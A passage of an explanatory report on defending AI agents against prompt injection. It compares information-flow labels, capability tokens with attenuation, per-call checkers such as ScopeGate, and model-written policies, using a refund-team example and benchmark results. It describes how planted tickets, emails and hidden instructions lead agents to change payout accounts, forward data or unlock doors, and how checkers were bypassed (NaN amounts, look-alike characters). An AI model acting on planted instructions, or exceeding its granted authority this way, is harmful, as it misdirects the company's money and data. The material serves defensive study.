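Some of the failures were mistakes, as in one Slack task where the agent asked for a list of channels it didn't need and the untrusted answer tainted its context. But most were refusals that the design intends. In many banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it, and a system that blocks outsiders' instructions has to block these too unless it can identify who wrote the file. In the banking and Slack environments, more than 40 percent of tasks require the agent to look at the data before choosing its next action.

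Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much the user leaves to outside text. Some requests specify everything, some leave a detail such as the amount to a document, and some leave the choice of action to outside text, as when a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list. Outside text is most dangerous in this last kind of request, which is also the kind people would most like to delegate. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the standard attack succeeded 87.5 percent of the time on these requests, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent on the two more specific kinds.

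AgentDojo may also understate how much defences hinder agents' work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences under attack on more open-ended tasks. Most of the defended agents still completed more than half of the tasks on AgentDojo, but on the new tasks every defended GPT-4o agent completed far fewer than the undefended one, and most of the defences blocked too much.

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLite, avoids tainting by making the agent commit to a list of all its intended writes before it reads anything. Code later allows a write only if its recipient, amount and other critical values appear in the user's request or the user confirms them. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than an undefended agent. But it completed only 28.1 percent of ordinary tasks, less than half as many as the undefended agent. In 43 percent of its failures, the list left out a write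 the task needed.

CapLite would stop almost all of the refund team's work, because the person asking for money is the outsider. A company instruction to handle today's tickets does not specify an order or an amount. FIDES has a milder version of the same problem. If the refund tool does not accept untrusted context, the Payer cannot make any refund that depends on reading a ticket.

### Misleading summaries and missing labels

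A label records who could have influenced a piece of text, not whether the text is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises emails and sends the summary to a colleague. One email contains an instruction for the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The agent still sends the message to the right person, and no policy blocks it, because untrusted text did not influence the decision to send it. A stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of anyone's email.

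False text may cause harm without containing an instruction, as with Wang and Mannby's forged records. In the refund team, a customer might falsely write that a parcel never arrived. The quarantined model would summarise the complaint accurately, and the company would refund someone who has the parcel. Labels do not address this kind of ordinary fraud.

Hiding text can also leave an agent with too little information. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o saw the amounts and dates, which were trusted, but never opened the hidden descriptions. It guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted text had reached the model.

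In their tests of FIDES, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it. This gives a clear baseline, but a company has no list of the places where attacks will arrive, so it has to decide whether to trust a colleague's email, a supplier's invoice or a shared spreadsheet that a customer once edited. Their count of zero successful attacks with checks on also depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES. After inspecting such cases by hand, they excluded attacks that the policy had blocked, actions that it allowed and changes to text that did not alter any tool call.

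Having the agent's own model write the policies worked badly in Xu and colleagues' tests. Progent, a system that asks the model for a list of permitted tool calls, let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. Larger models did not write safer policies, and in the Qwen3 family attack success rose from 3.0 percent on the smallest model to 14.2 percent on the largest. CapLite avoids the problem by deriving its rules from the tools' names and descriptions. A tool whose name begins with "get" or "search" normally counts as a read, and one whose name begins with "send" or "pay" counts as a write. The system blocks anything it cannot classify.

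### Typed answers, approvals and fresh contexts

A *typed answer* limits how much an outsider can express. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to pick from a list, and it adds the answer's type to the label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no but reject untrusted free text. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. That is one bit for a yes or no and two for a choice among "late", "damaged", "wrong item" and "other", compared with the roughly 33 bits needed for a ten-digit account number.

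This suits refunds well because the quarantined model picks the category, and code takes the order, the amount and the destination from the company's own records. A customer can still get a refund by lying. But no category means "send all future payments to this account", so the malicious ticket can't trigger that action. The drawback is lost detail, since every unusual complaint ends up under "other", where a person has to read it.

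One bit can also do harm if it decides whether to pay, because the damage depends on what the company lets each answer trigger, not on how much an attacker can express. Garby and colleagues add that an auditor of a particular run cannot tell a harmless exception of this kind from a real leak. Costa and colleagues did not include typed answers in their AgentDojo tests, so the figures above do not measure how well typed answers work.

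With *human approval*, the agent pauses when a policy would block an action and lets a person decide. Agent Framework supports this and shows the person the tool's name and the label that caused the problem. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* warns that an attacker or a model's mistake can trigger anything an agent can do for a user, so people will want to approve many actions. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. For example, if every request to the refund team starts with an untrusted ticket, genuine and fraudulent refunds produce the same warning, and the person approving them learns to ignore it.

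Approvals make more sense for changes to payout accounts, which are rare. Even then, the approver needs to check the change against a source other than the ticket, such as a phone number already on file. Approvals would also recover only some of the lost work. In Xu and colleagues' tests, where nobody answered approval requests, the unanswered requests accounted for 8 to 12 percent of CapLite's failures on ordinary tasks.

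*Fresh contexts* keep the taint from spreading. If the company starts a new Reader and a new Planner for each ticket, one malicious ticket cannot affect how the next is handled until the agents write to a shared record. LLMbda, a small programming language that Garby and colleagues designed for agents, has this built in. A program can *fork* a conversation, read something risky in the copy and then discard the copy, or it can *clear* the conversation. The answer returned from a fork keeps its label, so a fresh context protects the agent's other work but does not make the answer trustworthy. The agent also can't notice patterns across tickets, such as twenty customers naming the same new account.

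Garby and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the labels in LLMbda hold for every program in the language. Roughly, in any run that finishes, changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of the trusted results unless the program explicitly permits it. FIDES gives a weaker guarantee, because it tracks data that moves directly from one place to another but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda with its checks on completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. The LLMbda agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. These results are promising but cover only one of AgentDojo's four environments.

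The explicit permission is an operation called *endorse*, which marks untrusted data as trusted. Any useful refund system needs something like it, because the company eventually has to act on what a customer wrote. In LLMbda, an auditor can search the program for every use of *endorse*. Someone still has to decide, for each one, what check justifies trusting the customer's words.

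## How much authority should an agent pass on when it delegates?

Labels and fresh contexts make it harder for a stranger's text to steer an agent. If the text steers the agent anyway, the damage depends on what the agent's credentials allow. Those credentials matter more when agents start sub-agents, because each sub-agent needs some authority, and the easiest way to supply it is to pass on everything the parent has.

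### The trouble with sharing one credential

In the usual arrangement, which Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) describe in *Delegation Without Trust*, the main agent gets one broad credential, and every sub-agent and tool gets the same one. It is a bearer credential, meaning that it works for whoever presents it. If the refund team worked this way and the Payer started a sub-agent to look up delivery dates, that sub-agent could also change payout accounts. A thief who copied the credential from one agent could use it from anywhere, and the company could not cancel it without stopping all the other agents. The log would not help much either, because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, the credential that reaches a tool after several handoffs may identify only the software running the agents, and not the user they act for.

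Older systems limited such risks by having an administrator set up each account before use, but agents start other agents while they work, often with nobody watching. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) tested a standard installation of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, and found that it did not restrict sub-agents to the resources their roles required. They confirmed the problem with models from five other suppliers, so the fault probably lies in the framework rather than in a particular model.

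### The rule of attenuation

Attenuation is the rule that a child's grant must be a subset of its parent's. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, state one version precisely. A grant covers an action a on a resource r, with a budget of b calls, an expiry time e and a number d of further delegations. A parent may issue a child grant, marked here with primes, only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

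The child agent gets the same action on the same resource as its parent, with no more calls, no later expiry and fewer further delegations. Every chain of delegations has to end because the number of further delegations allowed, d, falls at each step. Other designs also let the parent narrow the action and the resource, for example from all orders to one.

If each delegation only narrows the grant before it, no agent in the chain can exceed the original grant, because a subset of a subset is still a subset. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves this by induction. The proof assumes that an enforcement point verifies the credential at every step, so a single tool that accepts requests without checking them breaks the guarantee.

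Several recent designs adopt attenuation, although *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes it as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. The rule only requires the delegated authority to be a subset of the parent's, and that subset can be the whole set, so a parent that passes on every action, order and dollar it controls still complies.

### Two delegations in the refund team

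Suppose 20 customers complain about late parcels on the same morning. The Payer starts a batch agent to handle the complaints, and the batch agent starts a separate agent for each order.

| | Payer | Batch agent | Order agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the grant | Finance manager | Payer | Batch agent |
| Actions | Issue refunds, change payout accounts | Issue refunds | Issue refunds |
| Orders | All | The 20 late parcels | Order 1182 |
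| Limit per refund | $500 | $100 | $40 |
| Number of calls | 200 | 20 | 1 |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. | 11 a.m. | 30 seconds after issue |
| Further delegations | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Who may use it | Payer only | Batch agent only | This order agent only |

If the ticket for order 1182 contains the false notice about a new payout account and the order agent acts on it by calling the payout tool, the enforcement point blocks the call because the grant covers only refunds. The agent also cannot refund another order, refund more than $40 or issue a refund in the afternoon.

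Narrowing authority at each delegation helps less when the attacker reaches an agent higher in the chain. A hijacked batch agent could waste up to $2,000, which is 20 refunds of $100. If the false notice reaches the Payer, the Payer can still change the payout account, because nothing above it removed that power.

The table also doesn't limit the total number of calls that an agent's children can make. If the batch agent gives its full budget of 20 calls to each of its 20 children, no child has a larger budget than its parent, but together they can make 400 calls. To prevent this, the enforcement point has to count the children's calls against the parent's budget, or the parent has to give up each call that it hands to a child.

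### How tokens enforce the rule

An agent can ignore limits written in a prompt, so the limits have to be part of a credential that agents cannot alter. The best-known design is the macaroon, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced for cloud services in *Macaroons*. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from an HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code for a message, but nobody can recover the key from the code.

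Suppose the payment service has a secret key K and issues the Payer a macaroon with the identifier id. Leaving out the Payer's own limits, the signatures are

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "refunds only, for these 20 orders")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "order 1182 only, up to $40")

The Payer computes s₁ by using its own signature, s₀, as the key. It sends the batch agent the identifier, the first caveat and s₁, but keeps s₀. The batch agent can add a caveat in the same way, which produces s₂. It cannot remove the first caveat, because it would need s₀, which it cannot recover from s₁. When the order agent requests a refund, the payment service recomputes the signatures from K and checks that the request meets every caveat.

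The Payer and the batch agent can narrow their macaroons without contacting the payment service. A caveat can also require proof from another party, such as a fraud-checking service that must approve each request. The main drawback, which Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge, is that only a service holding the secret key can verify a macaroon. If several services need to verify it, they all have to hold the key, and any of them could then issue new macaroons.

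Biscuit, a newer open-source token format hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, uses public-key signatures instead. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify a token, but only the issuer can create one from scratch. A holder narrows a token by adding a signed block of restrictions. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that a macaroon's caveat is just a string of bytes, so every developer has to invent a way to write and test conditions. Biscuit provides a small logic language for this.

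Cryptography protects the list of restrictions, but ordinary code must interpret those restrictions. ArdurAI's *ADR-017* (2026) records a mistake in one small project's verifier for Biscuit tokens. If a later block listed allowed tools, the verifier replaced the earlier list with the new one instead of keeping only the tools that appeared on both lists. A sub-agent could therefore have gained a tool that its parent lacked, even though every signature was valid.

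A company can also narrow a sub-agent's authority centrally. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes an online approach in which an agent asks an authorization server for a narrower token on its sub-agent's behalf. The server has to be available for every delegation, but it can record each one and refuse those that break company policy.

### Expiry, binding and revocation

*Expiry* limits how long anyone can misuse a token, but agents act so fast that a short lifetime may offer little protection. At 100 actions a second, a token that lasts 15 minutes allows 90,000 actions (API Evangelist, 2026). The order agent's grant therefore limits the number of calls as well as the time.

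*Binding* ties a token to one holder, which must prove its identity each time it uses the token, so a stolen token is useless on its own. Binding doesn't help if the attacker can also present the holder's identity. Dantuluri and Sundi tested this case, and the request succeeded, as they expected.

*Revocation* cancels a grant before it expires, and should also cancel every grant that descends from it. In Suresh and Gao's system, the enforcement point follows the chain from the sub-agent's token up to the root and rejects the request if anyone has revoked any token in it. This requires an up-to-date record of revoked tokens, which takes away some of the convenience of tokens that a service can verify by itself.

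Some products do the opposite. According to Ory's *Token derivation security*, revoking a parent key in Ory's product stops it from producing new tokens, but tokens already derived from it keep working until they expire. Ory, which makes login and access software, presents this as a way to avoid cutting off thousands of active sessions at once. In the refund team, if the company revoked the Payer's key at 10 a.m., the batch agent might keep issuing refunds until its token expired at 11.

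### A broker that narrows every grant

Dantuluri and Sundi combined these mechanisms in an authorization broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and their tools. Every chain of delegation starts with a grant from a person. When an agent delegates, the broker issues a short-lived token that carries narrower permissions and is bound to the sub-agent's identity. The broker checks each tool call against the token, without calling a model, and logs the chain of delegations. Revoking a token also invalidates any tokens derived from it.

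One experiment compared the broker with a system in which all agents share one credential, using 2,000 randomly generated delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions with the shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a restriction or using a token derived from a revoked one, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

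Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code. The figure of 1.5 also follows largely from the design. The broker allows only the actions listed in the grant, so the sub-agent could reach the one or two that its simulated task required. If the simulated grants had listed 500 actions each, it could have reached 500. The 8,100 is the size of the environment they built. They partly acknowledge this by emphasizing that the sub-agent's reach stays the same as the environment grows, rather than the size of the reduction.

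The experiment, which used no live model, shows that the code enforces its grants correctly in the cases tested. It does not establish how narrow grants would be in a real company, or how often a grant would lack something the agent needed.

The low overhead is more convincing, because other systems also add very little delay. Suresh and Gao's system handles a chain of three delegations in about 151 microseconds. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites another that verifies a chain in about 0.22 milliseconds per step. A model usually takes at least hundreds of milliseconds to respond. The main burden is running the broker, managing identities and deciding what each grant should contain.

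### Does a narrower grant stop a confused deputy?

Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks the confused deputy, which they define as a case where "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." This is hard to accept as a general claim, because a broker that checks whether an agent is authorized will allow any unintended use within the grant. The attack it blocked must have required something outside the grant.

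In the refund team, the narrow grant stops the order agent from changing the payout account, but the agent can still refund $40 to a customer who falsely reports a missing parcel, because the grant allows such refunds. Narrowing the grant therefore reduces how much a confused deputy can do, sometimes to almost nothing, but does not make it harder to trick.

The remaining damage also depends on which details the grant leaves unspecified. An attacker can do little with a grant for one refund of $40 to the card that paid for the order, but a grant for one payment of $40 to any account lets the attacker choose where the money goes. Emails are harder to limit this way, since a grant to send one message to one customer doesn't ensure that the message is true.

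Suresh and Gao add a check on where important values came from, similar to the integrity labels in FIDES. In their example, a grant to send money covers one call and expires after 30 seconds, and the recipient is marked as a protected value. If the recipient's name appears only in untrusted content, the system does not issue the token.

They tested the whole system on AgentDojo. With GPT-5.4, attack success fell from 33.2 percent to zero, and with GPT-4o it fell from 45.6 to 5.1 percent. Some of the attacks that still succeeded changed values that the policy did not mark as protected, or arrived through fields that it did not label as untrusted. Others only tried to get a false answer, which no limit on tools can prevent. The attackers did not adapt their text to the defence, so the zero may understate the risk.

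### L3M proves parts of the rule

The ArdurAI mistake shows how easily a verifier can break attenuation. One response is to prove that the code follows the rule. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) at Amazon do this for parts of a harness called *L3M*. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that also lets a computer check mathematical proofs about the code.

In L3M, a grant is a record that covers separate kinds of authority, such as which websites an agent may contact, which code branches it may change and whether it may start sub-agents. When the agent starts, the harness creates a token for each kind of authority in the grant. Every operation that touches files, the network or other programs needs the matching token as an input. If a grant excludes the network, the harness creates no network token and offers the model no tool that needs one.

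To start a sub-agent, the parent asks the harness for a child with a particular grant. The harness looks up the parent's own grant in a record that agents cannot edit. If any part of the requested grant exceeds the parent's, the harness refuses the whole request instead of trimming it. The parent also lends each child part of its own budget, which is counted in calls to the model. If a parent with 100 calls lends 30 to each of two children, it has 40 left, so starting more children cannot increase the total number of calls.

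Agents can also write their own tools. For example, an agent that has to read every file in a folder to find unfinished work can write a program to do this and add it as a tool the next time it starts up. The program has to declare which kinds of operation it uses, and Lean's type checker rejects it if it uses any others. When the program runs, it gets only tokens that the agent already holds, so it may save the agent hundreds of steps without expanding what the agent is allowed to affect.

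Each proof covers a particular check in the code, and some of the protection rests on assumptions.

| What Eisenach and colleagues prove | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|
| A child's grant at the start never exceeds its parent's | Grants that a person issues later |
| The harness creates tokens only for authority in the grant | Forged tokens, which automatic checks on the source code are meant to prevent |
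| A parent and its children cannot exceed the parent's budget | Later loans and repayments |
| A self-written program directly uses only approved components | What those components do, and hostile code that attacks Lean while it loads |

While writing the proofs, Eisenach and colleagues also found an exception to the simple rule. A child may use its parent's own working branches, which the parent's written grant doesn't list. A descendant can therefore have authority outside the root's written grant, so they had to include those branches in the claim they proved.

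All of this assumes that Lean, the Linux kernel and several other programs work correctly. A person can also give an agent an unrestricted shell, which can run any command, and the confinement argument then no longer applies. Eisenach and colleagues say that a hijacked agent can still do damage with the authority it was granted. L3M doesn't stop someone from giving the same agent both a company's private code and open access to the internet.

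The restrictions also reduce how much work agents complete. Eisenach and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on 37 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, with three attempts at each.

| Setup | Tasks solved (percent) |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, all permission checks off | 59.5 |
| L3M with a shell, no review of its commands | 41.7 |
| L3M with only reversible or token-limited tools | 27.0 |
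| The same, without self-written programs | 24.3 |

L3M solved about a third fewer tasks without a shell than with one. Even with a shell, it did worse than Claude Code, which Eisenach and colleagues attribute to using an early, untuned version of L3M. The larger gap between Claude Code and L3M without a shell therefore overstates the effect of limiting authority. The task selection may also have favoured Claude Code, since they chose tasks that it had finished within about an hour in an earlier public run. The benchmark measured the effect of removing tools, but nobody has yet measured how much narrowing grants across a large tree of agents reduces performance.

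### One policy for the whole system

With tokens, whoever holds the grant decides each delegation. Mandatory access control removes that choice by applying one set of rules that no agent can relax. The framework by Ji and colleagues does this with rules that forbid certain paths. One such rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool above low sensitivity.

Ji and colleagues use an example to show how the path rule differs from tokens. A user installs a web search agent from an outside supplier, and its hidden instructions tell it to have the front door unlocked before each search. The search agent has no access to the lock, so it sends a message to the smart lock agent, which opens the door. Attenuation does not help because the search agent passes on only a request, not any authority. The path rule blocks the action because the chain began with an unverified agent.

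A strict token system could stop this too, if the lock agent had no standing access and needed a token from whoever made the request. This is close to Hardy's solution for the compiler. A token system would not work for refunds, because customers can't pass on authority over the company's money that they don't have.

On AgentDojo, the framework cut attack success from 39.1 percent to zero. There is less evidence for multi-agent systems. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused deputy attacks between agents, so they demonstrated the defence against them only on the smart lock example. They also ran a multi-agent benchmark of travel and mortgage tasks, where agents completed slightly to moderately more tasks with the framework than without it. But they switched off the policy rules for that test because the benchmark's tools were simulated, so the results do not show how much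 legitimate work the rules would block.

Tests with a single agent provide better evidence on that. The rules blocked no legitimate tasks that needed one or two tools, and 5.1 percent (only two tasks) of those that needed three or more. Both blocked tasks used Wikipedia before making a health-related entry. Relabelling Wikipedia as trusted would fix both, but would mean trusting pages that anyone can edit. In a separate test with the framework's memory component switched on, the agent got 68.3 percent of tool calls right, compared with 73.0 percent without protection.

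The framework allows any action that no rule forbids, the opposite of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Users can also create permanent exceptions when prompted about a blocked action, so in practice the policy is less mandatory than its name suggests.

A path rule that keeps customer tickets away from the payout tool would suit the refund team, but the same rule for the refund tool would stop the team from issuing refunds. Path rules can inspect the values in a call, but they work best for blocking connections that should never exist. Tokens are better for permitting one refund on one order, and a company could sensibly use both.

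### Who decides how narrow a grant should be?

Attenuation sets a maximum for each grant, but somebody has to decide how much less to grant. Ji and colleagues would ideally allow only the smallest set of actions that a request requires, but they concede that this set is "often not known in advance". For example, an agent asked to fix a customer's problem has to read the complaint before anyone can tell whether it needs the refund tool, the address book or neither.

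Letting the parent agent decide how much authority to pass on guarantees only that a child gets no more than the parent had. The parent is the natural choice because it usually knows the most about the task, but an attacker may have misled it, and a hijacked parent can give its children all of its authority. Even an honest parent has a reason to grant more authority rather than less, since a child with too little will fail.

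Giving each role fixed permissions avoids this, but *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that fixed roles are not enough when the parent makes up tasks as it goes. It proposes that the software coordinating the agents check each requested permission against a preset boundary and against what the task needs. Code can do the first check reliably. The second requires understanding the task, and if a model does it, an attacker may be able to mislead that model too.

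Agents also seem to complete fewer legitimate tasks when a model writes the rules than when people do. On AgentDojo without attacks, GPT-4o completed 78.4 percent of tasks under Suresh and Gao's hand-written policies and 68.0 percent under Progent, where the model writes its own policy for each task. Both let through about the same share of attacks. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate calls because they allowed only the values the model had predicted it would need.

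The comparison favours the hand-written policies, however, because Suresh and Gao wrote them after reading the descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, whereas a company can't read next month's tickets before writing its policy. Hand-written policies can also contain mistakes. When Suresh and Gao ran an automatic check on their own policy for a customer service system, they found that two of the rules contradicted each other, so no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer's record.

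*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) suggests dividing the decision between the data's owner and the agent that delegates. It deals with companies that share data, where the owner has an interest in how far a partner's agents can pass it on. The owner sets an upper limit on the authority of all sub-agents, and the delegating agent can narrow the grant further. The limit applies only to what a sub-agent can request for itself, so it cannot stop a parent agent from reading a file and pasting the contents into its sub-agent's instructions.

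In the refund team, the finance manager could set limits on refunds for each type of complaint. For late parcels, the limit might be one refund, to the card used for the order, of no more than the order's price. Code would fill in the card and price from the company's records, as with typed answers. The batch agent could lower the amount but not raise it.

Some genuine requests would fall outside the ceiling, such as one from a customer whose card has since expired. A person would have to handle these. If there were too many, the manager might be tempted to allow refunds to any card, which would also let an attacker use a malicious ticket to send a refund to their own card.

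## What should be checked before each action runs?

The finance manager has to set limits before the tickets arrive, without knowing which orders, cards and amounts they will involve. Per-call authorization runs just before each call, so it can check the actual values. Many systems check only whether the tool is on the agent's menu and whether the values are in the right format, so they accept an attacker's account number.

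Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with LangChain, a widely used agent framework, and a simulated payment system. The test replaced a hijacked model with a fixed output containing a call to change the payout account to an attacker's. The framework's standard code made the change. When the same call went through a checking program called ScopeGate, ScopeGate blocked it before the tool ran.

### ScopeGate's checks on the refund team

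ScopeGate is ordinary code between the model and its tools. An operator writes the policy in advance, and ScopeGate applies it to every call in a fixed order.

1. *Scope.* The policy must list the tool.
2. *Allowed values.* Every restricted value, such as an account number, must be in a set that the operator has approved.
3. *Money ceiling.* The amount must be a finite number between zero and the tool's limit.
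4. *Idempotency key.* A payment must carry a unique label for that one intended action, so that the payment service can recognise a retry and avoid paying twice. The label comes from the software around the model.
5. *Default deny.* ScopeGate allows a call only if it has passed every earlier check. An error during checking counts as a refusal.

Suppose the refund team's policy lists two tools. The refund tool may send up to $100, and only to the "original card". The payout tool accepts one verified account.

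| Call that the Payer proposes | ScopeGate's decision |
|---|---|
| Delete a customer's record | Refused: the policy does not list the tool |
| Change the payout account to the number in the malicious ticket | Refused: not the verified account |
| Refund $4,000 to the original card | Refused: over the ceiling |
| Refund $40 without an idempotency key | Refused: no key |
| Refund $40 for a lost parcel, with a key | Allowed |
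| Refund $40 for a parcel that in fact arrived, with a key | Allowed |

Fixed lists and ceilings work better for payout accounts than for refunds, because the right account stays the same for years while the right refund depends on the order. With a $100 ceiling, the Payer can refund $100 on a $40 purchase unless the check also looks up the order's price.

In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared bypass attempts, which included look-alike letters, invisible characters, altered tool names and strange amounts. A language model then acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal before trying again. None of its 29 unauthorized attempts succeeded. ScopeGate also allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

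These samples are very small. Zero wrongful refusals in 10 calls is compatible with a true rate of up to 26 percent. The result of the 29 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10 percent if they were a random sample of attacks, but attacks are not random samples. ScopeGate gives the same answer to the same call every time, so its safety depends on whether an attacker can think of a call that its author did not. The prepared attacks exposed one such flaw in an earlier version. That version refused an amount if it was greater than the ceiling, and an attacker could enter NaN ("not a number"), a special value for which every such comparison is false. The current version requires a finite number within the range.

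A better reason for confidence is that the check only compares an account number with a list of one, which is hard to get wrong whatever the model has read. The 10 legitimate calls are almost no help in estimating how often a working company would run into refusals, because that depends on the policy the company writes.

### Keeping the policy out of the model's reach

A malicious ticket can change the account number that the Payer proposes but not the list of verified accounts, as long as no model can influence the list's source. Mellafe Zuvic applies this strictly, requiring that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly or when someone drafts the policy beforehand, and that the policy stay fixed for the whole conversation.

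The refund team could easily break this rule by accident if an engineer loaded the list of verified accounts from the case record, where the team keeps account details. Once the Scribe had copied the account number from the malicious ticket into the record, that number would be on the list and pass the check. The list should come from the finance department's system, which none of the agents can change.

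### Checking what a tool's code can do

ScopeGate relies on the refund tool only issuing refunds. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a tool that writes text to a file, as described, but also sends usage statistics over the network, which its description doesn't mention. Those statistics could leak information about a company's private code.

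A prototype built at Brown University applies policies to a tool's effects. A program analyses the tool's code without running it and lists everything the code could do, such as write files or contact the network. Before each call, software on the user's side compares the list with a policy, which might forbid all network access while the agent is handling sensitive data.

This analysis cannot determine which file a tool will write to, because the model chooses the file later. If a policy allows writing only in the project folder, the analysis alone would have to block every write. The tool's developer therefore wraps each write in a small sandbox that checks the actual location when the tool runs, and the analysis confirms that every write has a sandbox.

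Adam and colleagues tried this on three scenarios, each with a legitimate and a harmful version. Their method made the right decision in all six cases. Code analysis alone wrongly blocked one legitimate action, and a single sandbox around all the tools got only three cases right. The experiment shows that the idea can work, but six replayed recordings cannot establish how often it would. Adam and colleagues also supplied the policies themselves and tested tools written in Rust, which is easier to analyse than the Python and JavaScript used for many tools. Checking effects would reveal that a refund tool contacts an advertising company, but not that a refund is going to the wrong card, so the refund team would still need the checks on values.

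### Letting a model write the limits

Writing policies by hand is practical for a refund team, which repeats the same few tasks, but a general assistant gets requests that nobody foresaw. Several systems therefore generate new limits for each task and use fixed code only to enforce them.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype in which a model writes the policy before the agent starts. The model sees the user's request and other information that the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names, but not the contents of any email. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy allowed no deletions and allowed only messages that came from the user, went to work addresses and had "urgent" in the subject line.

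An agent with Conseca completed an average of 12.0 out of 20 office tasks, compared with 14.0 without a policy and none under a fixed policy that blocked every change. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security flaws. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to do whatever the urgent emails requested.

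That exception reflects one of two limits that Tsai and Bagdasarian call fundamental. A model that may not read untrusted text cannot predict which actions the text will legitimately require. The other limit is that a policy can be no better than the model's understanding of what the user wants.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, deal with unforeseen actions by letting the policy change during the task. A model writes the first policy from the user's request, then proposes updates as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

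A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy may remove permissions without approval, but adding one requires approval, either from a person or under a rule written in advance. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy adds any permissions. If a planted email leads the model to permit messages to an attacker, the solver detects the added permission and the change has to wait for approval.

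With Progent, attack success fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every added permission in these tests to represent a careless user, so the solver could not stop anything. The low figures therefore reflect how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the policies. Other models may do worse, as some did in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

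*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead Progent to relax its rules. Requiring approval for added permissions addresses this if the approver pays attention. When a person reviewed the first policy and every added permission, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded. But if nobody reviews the first policy, it may already be too broad. For example, if a request to handle today's tickets leads the model to allow payouts to any account, a malicious ticket would need no added permission to trigger a payout.

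*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the permissions an agent needs for a task instead of asking a model for them. It uses OAuth, the standard that lets one application act on a user's account in another. OAuth divides permissions into scopes, such as reading email or managing a calendar. The agent submits a plan, MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes that covers it, and the user decides whether to grant them. Given the same job, proprietary language models found the smallest set 70 to 83 percent of the time, and open models 20 to 34 percent. MiniScope's calculation added only 1 to 6 percent to the running time. The calculation also showed that ChatGPT's Gmail connector had requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough.

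MiniScope relies on the user to notice a bad plan, because the smallest set of permissions for that plan still allows it. Its scopes are also broad. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, without fixing the recipient or the amount. There may also be several equally small sets of permissions, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

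Model-generated limits seem safest inside limits that a person has written. Progent lets an operator add fixed rules that the model's policy cannot override. With such a rule for payout accounts, a badly written policy might still block a legitimate refund or leave the refund tool too loosely restricted, but it could not let an agent send the company's income to a stranger.

### Ten refunds of $90

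Suppose the Payer issues ten refunds of $90, each for a different order. Every refund is under the $100 ceiling, so ScopeGate allows all ten and the company pays out $900. Idempotency keys don't help, because the refunds are separate actions, not repeats.

A write budget limits the total. If the team has already paid out a₁, a₂, …, aₙ today and the daily budget is B, code allows another refund a only if

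a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ + a ≤ B

With a budget of $500, the first five $90 refunds come to $450 and the sixth fails the check. As with the call budgets of sub-agents, the total has to include refunds from every agent that can issue them. The check also has to reserve the money as it approves each call. Otherwise, if $100 remains and two agents each request $90 at the same moment, the check may approve both.

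If the whole company shares a single daily budget for refunds, an attacker who uses it up by 9 a.m. blocks every genuine refund for the rest of the day. Separate budgets for each customer or card would stop ten refunds to the same person without affecting anyone else, although an attacker with many accounts could get around them. A company would probably want both kinds of budget.

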